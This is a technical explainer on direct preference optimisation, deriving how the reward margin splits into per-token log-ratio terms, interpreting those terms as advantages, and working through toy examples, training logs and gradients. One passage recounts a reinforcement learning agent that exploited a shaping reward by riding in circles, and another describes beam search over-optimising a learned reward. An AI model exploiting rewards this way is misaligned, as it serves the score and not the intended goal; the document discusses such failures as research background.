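# Reward margins in offline preference optimisation and their per-token decomposition

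## What is the reward margin, and how does it split into token terms?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled to show which answer is better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both stages by training the language model directly on the labelled pairs with a single loss function.

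Offline preference optimisation trains a model on a fixed set of compared answers, without sampling new ones during training. DPO is its best-known form. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that practitioners took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked, and that open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO popular. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used it in 2025, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined it with a second loss. Lambert thinks DPO is a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results.

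DPO training increases the reward margin. For a pair of responses, the margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the dispreferred one, relative to a frozen reference model. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the margin is a sum of terms, one for each token in the two responses.

### Tokens, probabilities and preference pairs

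A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Given a prompt x and the part of the answer written so far, the model assigns every entry a probability of coming next. The DPO literature calls the model being trained the policy and writes it π. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, each action is the choice of one token.

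The probability of a whole response follows from these next-token probabilities by the chain rule, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. For a response y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. A product of several hundred such factors is a tiny number, so programs work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token with probability 1 contributes 0 to that sum, one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes about −4.6.

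A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. Papers and code often call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected", or "winning" and "losing". In the minimal example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the DPO component of the training library TRL, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". In the original recipe, a model generates both responses and human labellers pick one. Today a strong model more often does the labelling. A cheaper method replaces the labeller's judgement with the size of the model that wrote each response. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

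DPO compares the policy's probabilities with those of a frozen reference model. The reference is usually the model the policy started from, which has already learned from example answers through supervised fine-tuning. When the responses in a dataset come from a model that is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred responses alone, so that it is closer to the text in the data.

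### From a reward to a loss

The derivation of DPO starts from the goal of RLHF. Suppose that some function r(x, y) scores how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π, ref)

where the average runs over responses sampled from the policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, the average of log (π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) over the same samples. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward is reliable, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant β sets its price. A large β holds the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move.

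This problem has an exact solution. Both parts of the objective are averages over the same samples, so they combine into the average of r(x, y) − β · log (π(y | x) / ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) leaves a single log-ratio to minimise on average:

log ( π(y | x) / ( ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

This looks like another KL divergence, between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their total, Z(x), repairs that. The repair adds a term −log Z(x) to the objective, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, so it has no influence on which policy is best. What remains is a true KL divergence, and by Gibbs' inequality it reaches its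 minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy π⋆ is therefore

π⋆(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If one response's reward is 1 point higher than another's, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

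As a recipe for building a policy the formula is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10²² strings of just five tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log (π⋆(y | x) / ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any reward can thus be recovered from its own optimal policy, except for an unknown term β · log Z(x) that is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

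To connect rewards with data, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a score and that the probability of a judge choosing y⁺ over y⁻ is

exp(r(x, y⁺)) / ( exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻)) ) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 point gives 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The one quantity that nobody could compute drops out.

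The remaining step is ordinary statistics. The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy under training in its place and searches for the parameters that make the recorded judgements most probable. The part of the reward that survives the subtraction is the implicit reward of a response:

implicit reward of y = β · log (π(y | x) / ref(y | x))

The reward margin m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, and the loss for one pair is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded judgement:

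loss = −log σ(m)

The loss falls as the margin m widens, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore always pushes to widen a pair's margin further, though less strongly as m grows.

The derivation does not fix the zero point of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences under the Bradley-Terry model and have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. If the reference model gives every response some probability, exactly one reward in each family of equivalent rewards has the form of an implicit reward, so DPO loses no generality by restricting itself to that form. However, implicit rewards are not a reliable way to compare answers to different prompts. For example, a reward of 0.3 on one question and 0.1 on another does not mean the first answer is better.

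The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that a single score per response, passed through the logistic function, describes how people or labelling models choose. The second is that the policy can represent any probability distribution, whereas a real network has a fixed architecture and shares its parameters between all prompts. Throughout training, the policy is by construction the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. How closely that reward matches what the judges valued depends on the data and on how far training has gone, and the algebra does not guarantee a close match partway through.

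### The sum over tokens

Nothing so far has used the fact that responses consist of tokens. The implicit reward contains the log-probability of a complete response under two models, and the chain rule splits each log-probability into a sum over the same tokens. Subtracting the sums position by position gives one term per token:

token term of yₜ = β · log ( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

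The term is positive if the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does at that point in the text, negative if it gives a lower one, and zero if the two agree. Adding the terms over a response gives its implicit reward, and the margin becomes a difference of two sums:

m = (sum of token terms in y⁺) − (sum of token terms in y⁻)

This identity holds exactly at every step of training, for any pair and any two models that generate text token by token. Several recent proposals for changing DPO start from it, including *Se-DPO* (2026) and *TLRS-DPO* (2026), but they scale their token scores differently. *Se-DPO* includes β in each term, while *TLRS-DPO* leaves it out. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it out and multiplies by β after summing. At β = 0.1, scores without β are ten times as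 large as scores with it for the same probabilities.

Every token's term in the sum has the same coefficient β, so a comma has the same weight as the word that determines whether the answer is true. The training update can still differ between tokens, because it also depends on gradients. Each term depends on the text before its token. Once the two responses diverge, the same word has a different term in each, because the models predict it from different contexts. Tokens in the shared opening, before the responses first differ, have identical contexts, so their terms are the same in both responses and cancel out of the margin.

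Roitman describes how a program obtains the terms in one pass through each model. The program joins the prompt to each response and runs both sequences through the policy, which produces a logit, or raw score, for every vocabulary entry at every position. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then takes the log-probability of the response's token at each position and adds these values up, leaving out prompt tokens and padding. It does the same with the reference model, subtracts, multiplies by β and applies −log σ.

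Roitman warns that a program that doesn't leave out the prompt will train the model on the likelihood of prompts and get the effective β wrong. This warning seems too strong for the plain sum. The prompt is the same in both sequences and comes before either response, so its terms would cancel from the margin like those of any other shared opening. They would still distort the two implicit rewards when these are reported separately. Averaging over tokens instead of summing is a more serious change, because it replaces the margin with a different quantity whenever the responses differ in length.

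Most training code never shows the token terms. Lambert's version of the loss subtracts the log-probability of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, first under the policy to get the policy gap, then under the reference model to get the reference gap. It then subtracts the reference gap from the policy gap and multiplies the result by β to get the margin, which is the same sum in a different order. Since the reference model never changes, developers can also compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory. The usual version of this shortcut, which Roitman describes, stores only one total per response. Anyone who later wants the token terms has to run the reference model again, unless they saved its log-probability for every token.

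### A worked pair

In this example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the preferred response is "The capital is Canberra." and the dispreferred response is "The capital is Sydney." Each word and each full stop counts as one token, and β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, though they used 0.5 for summarisation. A real response would normally also end with an end-of-text token, which has its own term, but the example leaves it out. The probabilities below are invented and describe a policy some way into training.

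| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Token term | Contribution to m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (both responses) | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.0105 | 0 |
| capital (both responses) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| is (both responses) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.0182 | +0.0182 |
| full stop after Canberra | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.0105 | −0.0105 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.1204 | +0.1204 |
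| full stop after Sydney | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

For "Canberra", the policy's probability is 1.2 times the reference model's. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, and multiplying by β gives a token term of 0.0182. For "Sydney", the ratio is 0.12 to 0.40, or 0.3. Its logarithm is −1.204, which gives a token term of −0.1204. This term belongs to the dispreferred response, so subtracting it increases the margin.

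The implicit reward is −0.0105 + 0.0182 − 0.0105, or about −0.003, for the preferred response and −0.0105 − 0.1204, or about −0.131, for the dispreferred response. The margin is the difference, about 0.128. The loss is −log σ(0.128) = 0.631, down from the 0.693 at which every pair starts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin corresponds to a 53% chance that a judge would pick the Canberra answer.

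Whole-response probabilities give the same result. The reference model assigns the Canberra answer a probability of 0.308 and the Sydney answer 0.246, a ratio of 1.25. The policy assigns them 0.299 and 0.066, a ratio of 4.5. Training has multiplied the ratio by 3.6, and 0.1 times the logarithm of 3.6 is 0.128.

Almost all of the margin comes from one token in the dispreferred response. The drop in the probability of "Sydney" contributes 0.120 of the 0.128, about 94%. The rise in the probability of "Canberra" contributes 0.018, but the full stop after it cancels more than half of that. "The" has also become less likely, and its term is as large as the full stop's, but it has no effect on m because it is in the opening that both responses share. The preferred response as a whole has become slightly less probable, falling from 0.308 to 0.299, although the margin has grown and the loss has fallen.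 The pair is made up, but according to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the gap by suppressing dispreferred responses rather than by making preferred ones more likely.

If β were 0.5 in this example and the probabilities stayed the same, the margin would be 0.640 and the loss 0.423. With a larger β, the policy reaches a given margin with a smaller change in its probabilities, so the loss flattens sooner and the policy stays nearer the reference model.

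### What the training logs report

Training programs print a few averages as they run, and these are usually all that a developer sees of the margin. In TRL, the "chosen reward" is the average implicit reward of the preferred responses, and the "rejected reward" is the average for the dispreferred ones. The "margin" is the average difference between the two. "Accuracy", or reward accuracy, is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. If the Canberra pair were the only one in a batch, the program would log a chosen reward of −0.003, a rejected reward of −0.131, a margin of 0.128 and an accuracy of 1.

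At the start of a normal run, the rewards and margins are all zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. TRL uses such a copy unless the developer supplies a different reference. Every token then has the same probability under both models, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. The margin is zero even if the starting model already favours the right answer, as it does in the example by 1.25 to 1. A zero margin therefore means that training has not yet changed the odds between the two responses. If the first loss is clearly different from 0.693, the policy and reference model probably do not match. Accuracy is a poor guide at this point because ties do not count as correct orderings, so it starts at 0, not 0.5, apart from rounding noise.

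Later in a run the two rewards drift apart, but the chosen reward need not be positive, nor the rejected reward negative. In a sample log from walkinglabs' tutorial page *Training Metrics*, the chosen reward at step 5 is −0.0156 and the rejected reward is −0.0468. Both kinds of response have on average become less likely than under the reference model, but the margin is still positive, at 0.0312. By step 15 the chosen reward has risen to 0.2314 and the rejected reward has fallen to −0.1107, for a margin of 0.3421.

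The average margin can also be positive when many individual margins are not. The *DPO guide* for Thinking Machines' training service prints the log of a run at step 50, where the average chosen reward is 0.0536 and the average rejected reward is 0.0322, so the average margin is 0.0214. The accuracy is 0.569 over 255 pairs, which means that 110 of them do not yet have a positive margin.

The margin printed in the same log is 0.0021, although the two rewards differ by 0.0215. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the rewards, so one of the figures must be on another scale. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss over a batch can never be lower than the loss at the average margin. That minimum is 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.682 for a margin of 0.0215. The logged loss is 0.684, which is too low for the printed margin but consistent with the difference between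 the rewards. The example command in the guide sets β to 0.1, so the program most likely multiplied the margin by β a second time. Anyone comparing margins across training libraries should first check that the printed margin equals the chosen reward minus the rejected one.

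## Is a token's term a reward?

A response's token terms add up to its implicit reward, but the original derivation of DPO gives rewards only to whole responses, so it does not support reading each term as the reward for one token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived DPO again in *From r to Q\**, treating each token as a separate choice. They found that, at the optimum, a token's term equals its advantage, which in reinforcement learning is the token's reward plus the change in the value of what is still to come. A token that earns no reward itself can therefore have a large term if it raises the value of what is still to come.

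### One decision per token

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task that requires a series of choices. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the rule that leads from one state to the next, and the reward for each step. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The rule adds that token to the end of the text, with no chance involved. Because the text only grows, the process never returns to an earlier state, and it stops at the end-of-text token. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with one branch for each token in the vocabulary at every position.

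Let r(s, a) be the reward for choosing token a in state s. A response's total reward is the undiscounted sum of its tokens' rewards. The reward model in RLHF usually scores only complete responses, which fits this scheme if every token but the last has a reward of 0. Rafailov and colleagues point out a mismatch in RLHF, where developers train the reward model as if the response were one action but then run reinforcement learning token by token.

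Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, treat a chatbot's complete reply, rather than each token, as one action, followed by the user's next message. They see choosing token by token as an artificial way to make the search through possible replies manageable. If they are right, tokens may have no rewards of their own. However, language models do produce text token by token, and treating each token as an action gives the per-token terms a precise meaning.

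That meaning depends on three quantities. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the optimal policy can expect from there to the end of the response, minus the KL penalty along the way. The Q-function gives the prospects after a particular token:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

where s′ is the state after adding token a. The advantage of the token is Q(s, a) − V(s), the difference that choosing it makes to those prospects.

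At each position, the optimal policy faces the same problem that the previous section solved for whole responses, with a token in place of the response and Q in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

π⋆(a | s) = ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

V(s) = β · log ( sum over all tokens a of ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) )

The value V is 0 at the end of a response. Elsewhere it lies between the reference model's average Q and the highest Q, closer to the average when β is large and to the highest when β is small. Because V depends on Q and Q depends on the next V, the calculation runs backwards from the ends of the tree. This recursion is the soft Bellman equation. Blondel, Sander and colleagues use a special case of it in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025) to match next-token models one to one with energy-based models, which score whole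 sequences.

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and multiplying by β gives the result of Rafailov and colleagues:

β · log ( π⋆(a | s) / ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is the token term. The right side is the token's reward plus the change in future value, which is its advantage.

In the paper's notation, the Q-function also includes β · log ref(a | s). A model's logits, multiplied by β, are then Q-values up to a constant at each position, which is why the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "secretly a Q-function". The token term is the same in either notation.

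### Why only the value of the prompt has to cancel

Adding the terms along a response removes nearly all the values. The value of each state between the prompt and the end appears twice, once with a plus sign in the term of the token that leads to it and once with a minus sign in the next token's term. This is a telescoping sum, and it leaves

sum of token terms = total reward − V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the β · log Z(x) term from the original derivation, and it cancels from the margin as before. So at the optimum, the margin is the difference between the two responses' total rewards.

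Once the responses diverge, they pass through different states whose values can't be computed in practice. These values don't need to be known, because they cancel within each response. This argument requires both responses to run to their end. Truncating a long response leaves the value of the state at the cut in that response's sum, and nothing in the other response cancels it.

Comparing single tokens has the same problem. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that compares the token at each position of the preferred response with the token at the same position of the dispreferred one. The two tokens usually follow different text, so quantities that depend only on that text no longer cancel, and the method needs an extra weight to correct for them. If the two tokens at position 12 have terms of 0.3 and 0.1, the difference could come entirely from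 the values of the two states, so it doesn't show that the token with the larger term earned more reward.

### A tree with two steps

In a small example, the vocabulary contains only "a" and "b", and every response has exactly two tokens. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at both steps, and β is 1. The response "aa" receives a reward of 2 at its second token. Every other reward is 0.

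The calculation starts with the second step. After "a", the Q-values are 2 for another "a" and 0 for "b", so the value of that state is log(0.5 · e² + 0.5), or 1.43. After "b", no further reward is possible, so the value is 0. At the start, the Q-values are therefore 1.43 for "a" and 0 for "b", and the value is log(0.5 · e^1.43 + 0.5), or 0.95.

The token terms follow:

- First "a": 0 + 1.43 − 0.95 = 0.48
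- "a" after "a": 2 + 0 − 1.43 = 0.57
- "b" after "a": 0 + 0 − 1.43 = −1.43

The policy's probabilities give the same numbers. The optimal policy chooses "a" first with probability 0.81 and then again with probability 0.88, and the logarithms of 0.81/0.5 and 0.88/0.5 are 0.48 and 0.57.

None of these terms equals the token's reward. The first "a" has no reward, but its term is positive because it keeps the reward of 2 possible. The second "a" receives the whole reward, but its term is only 0.57 because the value of the state before it already included much of that reward. Choosing "b" there carries no penalty, yet its term is the largest in absolute size because it rules out the reward included in that state's value. The sums are 1.05 for "aa" and −0.95 for "ab", so the margin is exactly 2, the difference in reward.

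Both responses in this pair begin with "a", so the term for that token cancels out of the margin. It does count when "aa" is compared with "ba". The term for a first "b" is −0.95, and any token after it has a term of 0. The margin is again 2, but 1.43 of it now comes from the first position and 0.57 from the second, even though the reward is still given only at the end.

The token terms also depend on β. As β grows, the values approach the reference model's averages, and the terms for "aa" approach 0.5 and 1. As β approaches 0, both of these terms approach 0, while the term for "b" after "a" approaches −2. In that limit, the terms match the advantages in ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. The margin of "aa" over "ab" is 2 at every β. Two perfectly trained policies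 could therefore match the same rewards for all responses and still have different token terms, because their developers chose different values of β.

Some papers use "advantage" for another quantity. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen and colleagues calculate Q-values assuming that the reference model, rather than the optimal policy, generates the rest of the response. In the tree, this lowers the Q-value of the first "a" from 1.43 to 1. A policy that follows these Q-values chooses "a" first with probability 0.73, and its margin for "aa" over "ba" is 1.57 instead of 2. The telescoping result holds only for values that account for the policy's later choices.

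### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

The advantage is one of many ways to distribute a response's reward over its tokens. The general result predates language models and comes from work on reward shaping, the common practice of adding rewards to guide a reinforcement learning agent towards a distant goal. These added rewards can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

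Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding in a circle now gains nothing, since the agent loses on one half of the circle whatever it gains on the other. Ng and colleagues proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, preserves the optimal policy in every decision process. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the process, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy. Shaping preserves the optimal policy because it lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions do not change. The policy under a KL penalty depends on the same differences, so shaping preserves it too.

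At the optimum, DPO's token terms are a shaped version of the true token rewards, with V as the potential. Klassen notes that this potential gives every state a value of 0 under the new reward, which makes learning easy. Each step's reward already includes its later consequences, so the learner doesn't need to plan ahead.

Shaping also leaves preferences between complete responses unchanged. If the potential is 0 at the end of a response, the added terms sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for both responses in a pair. The table shows three sets of token rewards for the small tree. The middle column comes from a potential of 2 after "a" and 0 everywhere else.

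| Token | Reward at the end | Reward moved forward | DPO token term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "a" | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| "a" after "a" | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "b" after "a" | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| First "b" | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Either token after "b" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "aa" | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Total for "ab" | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| "aa" minus "ab" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One judge might care only about the finished response, as in the column with the reward at the end. Another might like responses that open with "a" but dislike a "b" that follows, as in the middle column. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both judges prefer "aa" to "ab" 88% of the time, and their preference probabilities also match on every other pair, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not show which judge produced them.

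Rafailov and colleagues see this ambiguity as a sign that DPO is flexible. They prove that for any set of token rewards there is a policy whose token terms predict the same preferences, so DPO can represent a reward spread over many tokens as well as one that arrives at the end. They also trace the ambiguity to the network's logits. A full set of Q-values determines the token rewards, which can be worked out backwards from the end because the process never returns to an earlier state. But the policy does not determine the Q-values, because adding the same number to all logits at one position leaves every probability unchanged. Each such shift corresponds to a different potential.

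Unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even if one knew the exact probability of every choice between complete sequences, potential-based shaping could still change the reward without changing those probabilities. Their theorem includes comparisons between sequences with different starting points, which force the potential to be the same at every starting point. DPO's preference pairs always share a prompt, so its data cannot establish even that the potential is equal across prompts. Their setting has a finite number of states and discounts later rewards, unlike the token process here, but the telescoping argument is the same.

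Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between arbitrary fragments of sequences, down to single steps, determine the reward of every possible step, assuming that judges consider only the reward collected within each fragment. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. In their example, two paths each take two steps and lose 1 point per step, but one heads for the goal and the other leads away from it. They expect most people to prefer the path towards the goal. Someone who judges fragments like this is comparing advantages, so even detailed labels might not reveal the underlying rewards. The two accounts of human judgement predict the same choices between complete responses to one prompt, so DPO doesn't depend on which is correct.

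Using an advantage as a reward is often harmless. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage this way preserves the optimal policies, then test advantages learned from simulated preferences in small grid worlds. In only 75 of 1,080 runs did treating the learned advantages as rewards give a different result from choosing the action with the highest advantage. In 73 of those 75, the difference matched a predicted bias, in which errors in the learned advantages made the agent either avoid ending the task or rush to end it. That bias came from loops, which text does not have, but similar errors in token terms could favour longer or shorter responses if a developer reused the terms as rewards.

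### What holds during training

A reward margin can always be split into token terms, but interpreting those terms as advantages is a stronger claim. For the reward behind the judges' choices, a token's term equals an advantage only when the policy is optimal for that reward.

A weaker version of the reading does hold throughout training. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the running sum of terms up to any token is an exact Q-value for the model's own implicit reward. This Q-value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(implicit reward/β) over all the ways the reference model could finish the response. In the tree, the possible endings after a first "a" give implicit rewards of 1.05 and −0.95. The average of e^1.05 and e^−0.95 is 1.61, and its logarithm is 0.48, the term of the first "a". The proof works for any two models because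 the policy's probabilities over all continuations add up to 1.

It follows that even a badly trained model's token terms are advantages for its own implicit reward. But that reward is made of the same terms, so the result is no evidence of what judges value. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the Q-value lies between the average and the maximum implicit reward over possible continuations. They argue that it could therefore be more accurate than estimates from sampled continuations, which can err in either direction. The bounds concern the model's own reward, so this argument depends on how well training has fitted that reward to the labels.

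A model can also fit its training data perfectly and still have the wrong token terms. Suppose the data for the small tree contain only comparisons of "aa" with "ab", and judges choose "aa" 88% of the time. A policy can match this rate by choosing a second "a" with probability 0.88 and leaving the first step at 0.5. This gives the correct margin of 2, but the first "a" gets a term of 0 instead of 0.48. Only comparisons with responses that start with "b" would correct that term. Real preference data cover a tiny part of the tree of possible responses, so most terms depend on how the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on.

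Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how closely the learned advantage matches the true one depends on the training data. Their direct evidence that the match is close enough to be useful is a few examples, including a summary into which they inserted a wrong salary. The terms also change considerably during training. *Se-DPO* reports limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest terms early in training and the 20% with the largest terms at the end. The ranking gradually approaches its final order, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because any ranking must match its own endpoint by the end of the run.

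*Se-DPO* also addresses the problem of non-uniqueness. It accepts that the reward could be distributed in other ways and uses the log-ratio split as a convention, because anyone with the same policy and reference model will obtain the same terms. With β and the reference model fixed, this split is the only member of the shaping family in which every state has a value of 0, which makes the convention less arbitrary. This is a good reason to use the terms to measure what training changed at each token. It does not make them the judges' token rewards, and a different reference model would give different terms for the same policy.

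### Searching for reward by searching for likelihood

The advantage reading has a practical consequence for methods that search through possible continuations while a model writes. Such methods typically use a reward model and a separate value model to decide which partial responses to keep. Rafailov and colleagues show that an optimal DPO policy can replace both. Consider a search for the next few tokens that maximises

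sum of ( r(s, a) + β · log ref(a | s) ) + value of the last state

When the token terms replace the rewards, the reference probabilities cancel and the values telescope. This leaves the value of the starting state plus β times the log-probability of the chosen tokens under the policy. The starting value is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the search, even with the minus sign the paper prints before it. The best continuation is therefore the most probable one. In the tree, the policy gives "aa" a probability of 0.71 and each of the other responses about 0.10.

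The reference model's log-probability is part of this objective, so the search favours text that has high reward and is likely under the reference model. A program searching for reward alone would have to rank continuations by the sum of their token terms.

Rafailov and colleagues tried likelihood search on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, after training it with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They used beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial responses one token at a time, keeping the most probable at each step. They then had GPT-4 compare the summaries of 256 held-out posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Across models trained with three values of β, searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. In one example with 20 beams, the model finished summarising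 a post about a needle injury at work and then began copying the post.

The researchers attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which a wider search finds responses that score well because of errors in the learned reward. They saw a similar pattern in a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same dataset with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Using two beams made that model's summaries better and shorter, but using more made them worse and longer. These results fit the view that beam search on a DPO model is a search over an imperfect reward, but they are not a strong test of it, because the researchers did not compare the gain with that from beam search on the reference model. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward learned through DPO and how much from choosing more probable text.

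## How does the training update reach each token?

DPO trains the policy by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss on a pair depends on the parameters only through the margin, and the margin is a sum over tokens, so the update is also a sum with one part per token. A token's part of the update is not proportional to its term in the margin. In the Canberra example, the term for "Sydney" is more than six times as large as the term for "Canberra", but the update pushes the two words equally in opposite directions.

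### One multiplier for the whole pair

The slope of the loss −log σ(m) with respect to the margin is −σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is the pair weight. It equals the probability that the Bradley-Terry model, using the current implicit rewards, gives to a judge picking the dispreferred response. The margin is β times a difference of log-probabilities, plus a constant from the reference model. By the chain rule of calculus, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

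β · σ(−m) · [ sum over y⁺ of ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − sum over y⁻ of ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here ∇ log π is the gradient for one token, the direction of parameter change that raises its log-probability fastest. A training step pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and pushes down that of every token in the dispreferred one. Every push has the same multiplier, β times the pair weight. The Canberra pair has a margin of 0.128, so its pair weight is 0.468 and its multiplier is about 0.047.

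The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they have no gradient and drop out of the brackets. They affect the update only through m, which sets the multiplier. Suppose the reference model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.12, the same as the policy. The largest term in the pair would then be zero, and the margin would shrink to 0.008. The multiplier would rise from 0.047 to 0.050 for every token, including "Sydney".

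The gradients that share this multiplier can still differ greatly in size. *ConfPO* (2025) found that, in both kinds of response, most tokens have small gradients and a few have very large ones. Its main measurements use SimPO, a related method without a reference model, but it reports the same pattern for DPO. Some methods give up the shared multiplier. For example, *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) scales each token's term by a quality score for its sentence.

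### From the multiplier to the logits

A token's gradient runs through the whole network, but the part that links its log-probability to the logits has a simple exact form. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives it for the preferred response. If the policy gives vocabulary entry v the probability π(v) at some position, the push on its logit is

- β · σ(−m) · (1 − π(v)) if v is the token in the response
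- −β · σ(−m) · π(v) if v is any other entry

The signs reverse in the dispreferred response. These numbers describe the push on each logit, which can differ from its final change. Training updates the parameters, and the logits change as a result.

In the shared opening, the upward push from the chosen response exactly cancels the downward push from the rejected one for every logit and every parameter, just as the token terms cancel.

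The two responses share the same text up to the first token where they differ. At that token, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.12. The preferred response pushes the logit of "Canberra" up by 0.40 times the multiplier, and the dispreferred response pushes it up by another 0.60 times the multiplier. They push the logit of "Sydney" down by 0.12 and 0.88 times the multiplier, respectively. In total, the logit of "Canberra" is pushed up by exactly the multiplier and that of "Sydney" down by the same amount, whatever the probabilities are. For every other city, the two contributions cancel.

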